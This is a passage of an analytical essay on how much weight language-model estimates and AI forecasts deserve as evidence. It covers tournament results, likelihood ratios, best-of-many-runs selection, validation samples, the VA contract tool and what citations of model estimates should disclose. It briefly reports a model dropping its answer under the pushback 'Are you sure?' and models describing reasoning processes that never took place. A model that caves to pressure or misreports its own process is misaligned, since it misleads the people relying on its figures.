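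AI systems have also risen quickly in the Metaculus Cup, a popular contest for people in which bots can compete but not win prizes. In September 2025, NDTV's *AI Beats Humans In Predicting Future At International Competition* (2025) reported that the best AI system had come eighth. One came third in spring 2026, according to Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that on 20 August 2026, with the summer contest still under way, an AI system was in first place, ahead of two people, and AI systems held five of the top ten places.

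The Cup has only about fifty questions a season, so luck plays a large part in who wins. De Neufville compares such results to exhibition matches, even though he works with Preseen, which makes one of the leading AI forecasters. Alexander gives "Will the US attack Iran?" as an example of a Cup question. A good forecast on that question improves one score out of about fifty, and a forecaster needs many more good forecasts to reach the top.

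A third comparison points the same way. ForecastBench scores forecasters on a scale where answering 50% to everything earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives these scores:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters, people chosen for their excellent records | 68.9 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 |
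| Language models with no special tuning | Just over 61 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported the near-tie in July. But the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, while the AI systems are answering new ones, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. On some questions, ForecastBench also shows forecasters the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they saw and that none demonstrably beat it, so some of the apparent skill may come from the market.

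### Which questions the record covers

The tournament results are a good reason to trust a well-built AI forecaster on similar questions, meaning those with precise wording, plenty of public information and an answer within a few months. A business that wants to know how likely a competitor is to go public by March could reasonably use one instead of hiring a forecaster. In spring, the bots did slightly better than the professionals on 21 questions with numerical answers, though that is too few to establish a lead.

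The bot that won the spring tournament, GreeneiBot2, is a different system from the chatbot a person types a question into. It searches several news and research services at once and combines forecasts from multiple runs. Metaculus also enters simpler bots of its own, which give a model a news summary and one fixed prompt. None reached the top ten in spring. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in the spring Cup, a simple bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd among the 54 forecasters who answered most of the questions.

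Ordinary models may soon catch up with the specialised systems. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts them about six months behind and expects them to match top human forecasters by the end of the year. But a better model would not fix a badly posed question. Metaculus's prompt, though simple, defines what counts as a yes and instructs the model to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes and how each outcome could come about before giving a probability. The Jerusalem Post's prompt did none of this. It also did not specify a time zone, so ChatGPT gave one date in Israeli time and the other in American time.

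Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the Metaculus results because a good record on short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in doubting the bots, but nobody can yet have a long record of AI forecasts that took ten years to resolve.

How reliable forecasters are also depends on the subject. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and AI solved one in September. One surprise proves little, as does one accurate forecast, but Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

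Tournaments also leave out questions that never resolve, such as whether the US would still have attacked on 28 February if the Geneva talks had gone on for another week. The most similar questions that can resolve are conditional ones, which ask how likely an event is if something else happens first. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Newer systems have probably improved, but Alexander had found no expert willing to guess by how much.

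Even a correct conditional forecast may not reveal a cause. Alexander's example is a forecast that the economy will do badly if the Democrats win an election. The forecast could be accurate because a weak economy helps the opposition win, even if electing Democrats does no harm.

The institute is using the strategy game Freeciv to measure how well AI systems answer all three kinds of question. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what would have happened otherwise. It is uncertain whether forecasters' accuracy falls by the same amount in the real world as in the game when they move from ordinary questions to causal ones.

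## What a cited model estimate can and cannot establish

When a policy paper cites a language model's estimate as evidence, it assumes that the true value is probably close to the number the model produced. It is easy to confirm that the model produced the number, but trusting it requires a reason to think that the model's estimates tend to be accurate on questions of this kind. One correct answer, such as Grok's date for the attack on Iran, is not enough.

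The economists Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, compare statistical methods to contracts. To interpret a result in a particular way, for example as showing a cause, a researcher has to defend certain assumptions. They found that language models lacked such a contract, so people can disagree about what kind of evidence a model's estimate is.

### An instrument, a witness or a draft

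One view treats the model as a measuring instrument. People trust thermometers without knowing how they work because somebody has checked them against known temperatures. On this view, a model's estimates can be trusted if its estimates on similar questions were close to the truth, even though its written reasoning may not show how it reached them. Vivalt's test checked forecasts for economic trials in this way, and half of GPT-6 Astra's were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. Someone planning a similar trial can cite a forecast from the same model together with that error. But accuracy on short trials doesn't establish how well the model can predict what a new institution would do over 30 years.

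One can also treat the estimate as testimony, the source of most of what people know. It is reasonable to believe witnesses who are usually right and who have something to lose if they are wrong. An economist who gives a minister a figure can explain it under questioning, withdraw it and lose her reputation over it. A chatbot can produce an explanation, but it has no career at stake, and questioning can change its answer. Claude, for example, abandoned its recommended prices after someone asked "Are you sure?" For much the same reason, many courts do not let lawyers ask their own witnesses leading questions.

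The comparison with testimony works better if the witness is the organisation that publishes the estimate. A think tank has a reputation to protect and staff who can answer questions. It can't blame the model for a bad number it publishes, just as a newspaper remains responsible for a claim it printed on a source's word.

The most cautious view is that the estimate is only a worked draft. Readers can look up the population, argue about how often people tune their pianos and replace any factor they doubt. After that, it doesn't matter who wrote the first version, so this view requires no trust in the model. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction about research. They consider closed models, which people can use only through a company's service, unsuitable for most conclusions about how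 models behave, but accept their use for producing solutions that people can verify, as in work on mathematical proofs.

Estimates are harder to verify than proofs, though. Checking every step of a proof establishes its conclusion, but five factors that each look reasonable could combine to give anything from 2 piano tuners to 2,400. Some estimates don't list any factors, and a reader who accepted only estimates that show their working would have to ignore a bare forecast from GPT-6 Astra, despite the model's good record.

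The total is therefore worth citing if the model has a good record on the same kind of question, even if nobody can follow how the model reached it. If nobody has tested the model on similar questions, the estimate is a draft, and only its factors are useful. A respected publisher gives readers some reason to expect that a good record exists, but the publisher still has to show them the record.

### How far a number should change the odds

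Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a new piece of evidence should change someone's mind:

**new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true / chance of this evidence if the claim is false)**

A number supports a claim only to the extent that it would have been different if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio measures this support by dividing the probability of getting the number if the claim is true by the probability of getting it if the claim is false.

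Suppose a department wants to know whether a new tool would save 10 million hours a year or 5 million, and considers the two equally likely. It asks a model whose answers centre on the true value, with one standard deviation being a doubling or a halving. The model answers 10 million or more. That would happen 50% of the time if the true figure were 10 million, and 16% of the time if it were 5 million. The ratio is about 3.2, which raises the probability that the true figure is 10 million from 50% to 76%.

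This example generously assumes that the model's answers vary with the true value. A model that had learned about such tools mainly from advertising might answer 10 million in both cases. The ratio would then be 1, and the answer would be worthless however precise it looked. Nobody can work out the ratio from the estimate alone, without other cases where the answer is known.

A rough estimate can still support a rough claim. If the tool costs as much as 200,000 hours of staff time and is estimated to save 10 million hours, it would be worth buying even if the estimate were ten times too high. But the estimate would be little help in choosing between this tool and a rival that might save 12 million.

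### Choosing the best of ten runs

Someone who wants a high number can ask several times and publish the highest answer. This prompt selection raises the published number even if the model is unbiased. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the middle. If one standard deviation is a factor of 2, the highest of ten runs is on average about 2.9 times the median (2^1.54).

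| Runs | Highest run compared with the median | Chance that at least one run is double the median or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 times | 16% |
| 3 | 1.8 times | 40% |
| 5 | 2.2 times | 58% |
| 10 | 2.9 times | 82% |
| 30 | 4.1 times | 99% |

Selecting among runs also makes the estimate much weaker evidence. In the department's case, the chance that at least one of ten runs reaches 10 million is 99.9% if the true figure is 10 million and 82% if it is 5 million. The ratio of these chances is 1.2, compared with 3.2 for a single run, so the result raises the probability that the true figure is 10 million only from 50% to 55%. A reader who sees only the published figure can't tell which ratio applies.

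An analyst may do this unintentionally by blaming a low answer on the prompt's wording, changing it, and stopping when the answer looks sensible. Repeating one prompt may produce little variation, but changing the wording or the model usually adds more.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much the choice of model and prompt matters when researchers use language models to label text. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. A typical hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. In 94.4% of the cases where human labels showed no significant effect, labels from at least one combination of model and prompt did show one.

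That figure partly reflects the number of attempts. Even 50 independent tests, each with the usual 5% risk of a false positive, would have a 92% chance of producing at least one false positive. More worryingly, in 68.3% of cases with a true difference, at least one combination reversed its direction.

Researchers who chose one reasonable combination at random would also have drawn an incorrect conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses with the most capable models in the study, and for half with the smallest. They would have missed true effects more often than they found false ones. The risk of an incorrect conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology with some models. Differences in the prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in this risk, so careful wording did little to reduce it.

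These results show that a plausible prompt and a capable model are not enough to make a result reliable. They don't show how far a single estimate of hours or pounds would move, because they concern labels and a pass-or-fail test of significance, where a small change in the labels can reverse the conclusion.

### When several models agree

Suppose one source's estimate triples the odds of a claim. If four more sources gave the same estimate and their errors were independent, the five together would multiply the odds by 3^5, or 243.

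Language models are far from independent because their training data overlaps substantially, as Ludwig and colleagues note. On Fermi questions, the errors of two different models correlated at 0.59. At that correlation, five models count as about 1.5 independent sources, and their agreement raises the odds by a factor of about 5, instead of the 243 that five independent sources would give. Adding more models hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would count as only 1.7 sources.

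Human experts aren't fully independent either, because they read the same journals and go to the same conferences. But they may have worked in different places and collected their own data. If their errors correlated at 0.2, a figure chosen only for illustration, five experts would count as 2.8 independent sources, and their agreement would raise the odds by a factor of about 21. Experts who all rely on one famous study could be less independent than the models.

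Disagreement between models is easier to interpret. When one model rates under 0.1% of British jobs as highly exposed to AI and another gives 38% that rating, at least one of them must be badly wrong.

A published estimate can also influence later estimates that then seem to confirm it. Suppose a think tank publishes a model's figure of £40 billion, newspapers repeat it, and a developer trains a new model on their articles. A year later, an official asks the new model for a second opinion and gets £38 billion. The new model might have produced that figure even if the original was wrong, so the agreement provides almost no evidence that the original was right. Web search can cause the same problem within a day if the second model finds the think tank's page and uses its figure.

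Jessica's post on a statistics blog, *Forking paths in LLMs for data analysis*, describes a similar fear that people will publish mediocre AI-made analyses, which then enter the training data of later models. An official can reduce the risk by choosing a model whose training cutoff predates the first estimate and switching off its web search, though the two models may still share older mistakes.

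### What a validation sample can correct

Ludwig and colleagues don't try to judge in general whether models are reliable. They set one requirement for prediction and another for measurement.

When a language model is tested on prediction, the questions must not overlap with its training data in a way that inflates its accuracy. In one test, GPT-4o predicted whether 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016 would pass each chamber, given only a short description of each bill. It was right 91.2% of the time for the House and 92.5% for the Senate. But only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% the Senate, so predicting failure every time would have been slightly more accurate.

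Completion tests gave clearer evidence that the model had seen the bills before. Given the first half of each description, it completed 344 word for word, and it still completed 330 when the prompt told it to ignore everything from after the bill's introduction. A similar instruction did not help with 10,000 financial headlines from 2019, where exact completions rose from 60 to 73.

A forecast of a future event meets this requirement automatically. For past events, researchers can use a model with published weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and test it only on documents written after its release. They can also use confidential documents that no developer could have obtained.

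Using a model for measurement requires a validation sample. The researcher picks some cases at random and measures them by a method they would use on every case if they had the resources. Comparing the results with the model's answers shows how large the model's errors are and where they occur.

Suppose a model sorts 5,000 bills by topic. It labels 30% of the bills from Democrats as being about health and 20% of those from Republicans, a gap of 10 points. Experts then label 250 of the bills, chosen at random. They find that the model's share was 6 points too high for Democrats and 2 points too high for Republicans. The correction is:

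**corrected gap = gap in the model's labels − gap in the model's errors**

This gives 10 − 4, or 6 points. If the model's share had been 6 points too high for both parties, the original gap would have been right. Errors distort a comparison only when they differ between the groups, and readers can't tell from a model's overall accuracy whether they do. A model that labels 95% of bills correctly can still create a false gap if most of its mistakes are on one party's bills.

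Ludwig and colleagues simulated this with samples of 5,000 real bills, 250 of which had human labels. Most combinations of model and prompt gave substantially biased results without the correction. The correction removed almost all of the bias and gave 95% intervals with about the right coverage. The corrected results were also more accurate than results from the 250 human labels alone, so the model's flawed labels still added useful information. Results were similar with 125 human labels.

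The correction also gives researchers much less to gain from choosing a prompt for the result it produces. When Ludwig and colleagues used five models and nine prompts to label financial headlines as good or bad news, the estimated link between the labels and share prices varied in size and even in direction. After correction, the estimates from every model and prompt are of the same quantity, so a researcher who searches through them can exploit only the remaining chance variation.

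Baumann and colleagues are less optimistic. In their tests, 100 human labels alone often gave the best protection against false positives, with an error rate of around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. Corrections brought false positives down to the intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because uncorrected labels make the evidence look more precise than it is. Researchers who mainly want to avoid false positives may do better using only a small set of human labels.

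The same requirement applies to estimates used in public argument. The Tony Blair Institute could have validated its figure by timing people as they did a random sample of its tasks with and without AI. Anthropic could do the same with a sample of the work in its conversations. But no one can measure, even in principle, how the telephone would have developed without Bell, so no validation sample can correct that estimate.

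A researcher could avoid the problem by defining the quantity of interest as whatever the model answers. But then, as Ludwig and colleagues point out, the researcher would have to ask with every new model whether to revisit the old findings, and would have learned about the model rather than the world.

### Contract values at Veterans Affairs

Some wrong numbers from models are misread facts rather than estimates. In June 2025, ProPublica reported on an AI tool that the US Department of Veterans Affairs had used to find contracts to cancel. Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), finished the first version on his second day on the job.

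The tool gave older OpenAI models roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract and asked for its total value, among other details. The tool valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. According to ProPublica's companion article, the model copied an irrelevant number from the page in some cases. In others, it had an outdated version of the contract.

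Anyone could show that these values were wrong by looking up the contracts in USASpending, a public database that already held the correct figures. This check requires no validation sample or theory of how models make mistakes. Because the correct figures were already available, there was also no good reason to ask a model for them. No record contains the number of hours a tool would save, so a bad estimate of that number can go undetected much longer than a misread contract.

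The tool also labeled some contracts "munchable", Lavingia's word for those the department could do without. It gave this label to a contract for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients safely, even though the model had marked every field "not found". Without any details of the contract, the model would have given the same label to a vital service as to a useless one, so the label had a likelihood ratio of 1.

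Revising a prompt can bias the results, much as selecting runs can. ProPublica found that the only clarifications made in response to past errors dealt with cases where the tool had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia thought a colleague had probably complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. If people correct errors in only one direction, the results will drift that way, even if each correction is justified.

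Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected the contract values and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. He also told ProPublica that he would never recommend running his code and following its output. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the role of AI in choosing the contracts had not been disclosed. But Lavingia had posted a version of the code publicly on GitHub in late March, and some VA contractors who saw it sent him questions.

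### Whether human estimates are any better

People who rely on model estimates can reply that governments routinely act on unchecked human figures. In May 2025, for example, the same department told Congress that a single contract action was worth more than $21 billion. Its inspector general later found that the value was just over $74 million, so the department had overstated it by a factor of about 284. Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026) reports that the inspector general blamed officials who didn't understand contracting terms and a dashboard that miscalculated values.

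The VA also overstated the total, initially reporting that it had ended contracts worth $120.9 billion, about 110 times the true figure of $1.1 billion (Oliverio, 2026, *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*). Fahrenthold, Nehamas and Singer-Vine found in *Facing painful cuts, the VA reported dubious savings to DOGE* that the VA had claimed credit for cancellations it had not made.

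A figure isn't reliable just because people produced it. GPT-4 predicted the results of survey experiments about as well as pooled human forecasters, and the best forecasting bots have roughly matched professionals. Someone who would accept an untested expert's forecast on such questions has no good reason to reject a tested model's forecast.

The weakness of human figures is a reason to ask for validation of both human and model estimates, and it does not make an unvalidated model estimate any stronger.

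Human errors may also be easier to trace than a model's, because investigators can question the people involved. One official told the inspector general that DOGE representatives "wanted to claim credit for any contracts that ended", which explained why a list of 1,667 supposed terminations contained only 366 real ones and included completed orders for prosthetics and wheelchair ramps. A model can give a reason for its error, but it may describe a process that never took place. Jessica points out that human statistical consultants are black boxes too, though perhaps easier to debug, because they tend to work from a smaller set of principles.

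The other difference is that a model makes it cheap to get ten estimates and publish only the highest, and nobody else has to see the other nine. Doing the same with experts means paying all ten, and nine of them would know about the lower figures.

### What a citation should disclose

A good citation gives readers what they need to judge the number and, ideally, to reproduce it. Reproducing it is difficult with closed models. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers. Performance changed by as much as 60% when OpenAI replaced its March 2023 versions with new ones in June. OpenAI no longer offers either of those versions of GPT-3.5. Most chat services also add hidden instructions to the user's question. Giving the version and date won't let anyone repeat the run on a withdrawn model, but it warns readers that today's model may give a different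 answer.

A citation of a model's estimate should therefore include:

- the model, its version, the date of the run, and whether it could search the web
- the full prompt, including any figures that might have acted as anchors
- the number of prompts, models and runs that the authors tried, and the spread of all the results
- the factors behind the total, separating those that come from records from those the model supplied
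- the model's training cutoff, if the answer or an earlier estimate might have been in its training data
- what the authors checked the model's estimates against, how they chose those cases and how large the errors were, or a statement that they made no such check
- who takes responsibility for the figure, and what they stand to gain from it

Baumann and colleagues also recommend that researchers register their model and prompt before they begin, so they can't quietly change either after seeing the results.

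Most of this can go in an appendix, and the essentials fit in a short paragraph. For the department's new tool, it might read:

> We estimate that the tool would save 6 million hours a year. This is the median answer from asking the model the question in the appendix 30 times on 3 November, with web search off. The middle 80% of answers ran from 2.5 to 15 million. Two earlier wordings gave medians of 4 and 9 million. Nobody has measured this tool's savings, but on 40 similar tools with measured savings, the model was typically wrong by a factor of 3.

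Given this, the true saving could easily be 2 million or 18 million hours, so readers can ask whether the tool would still be worth its price at 2 million.
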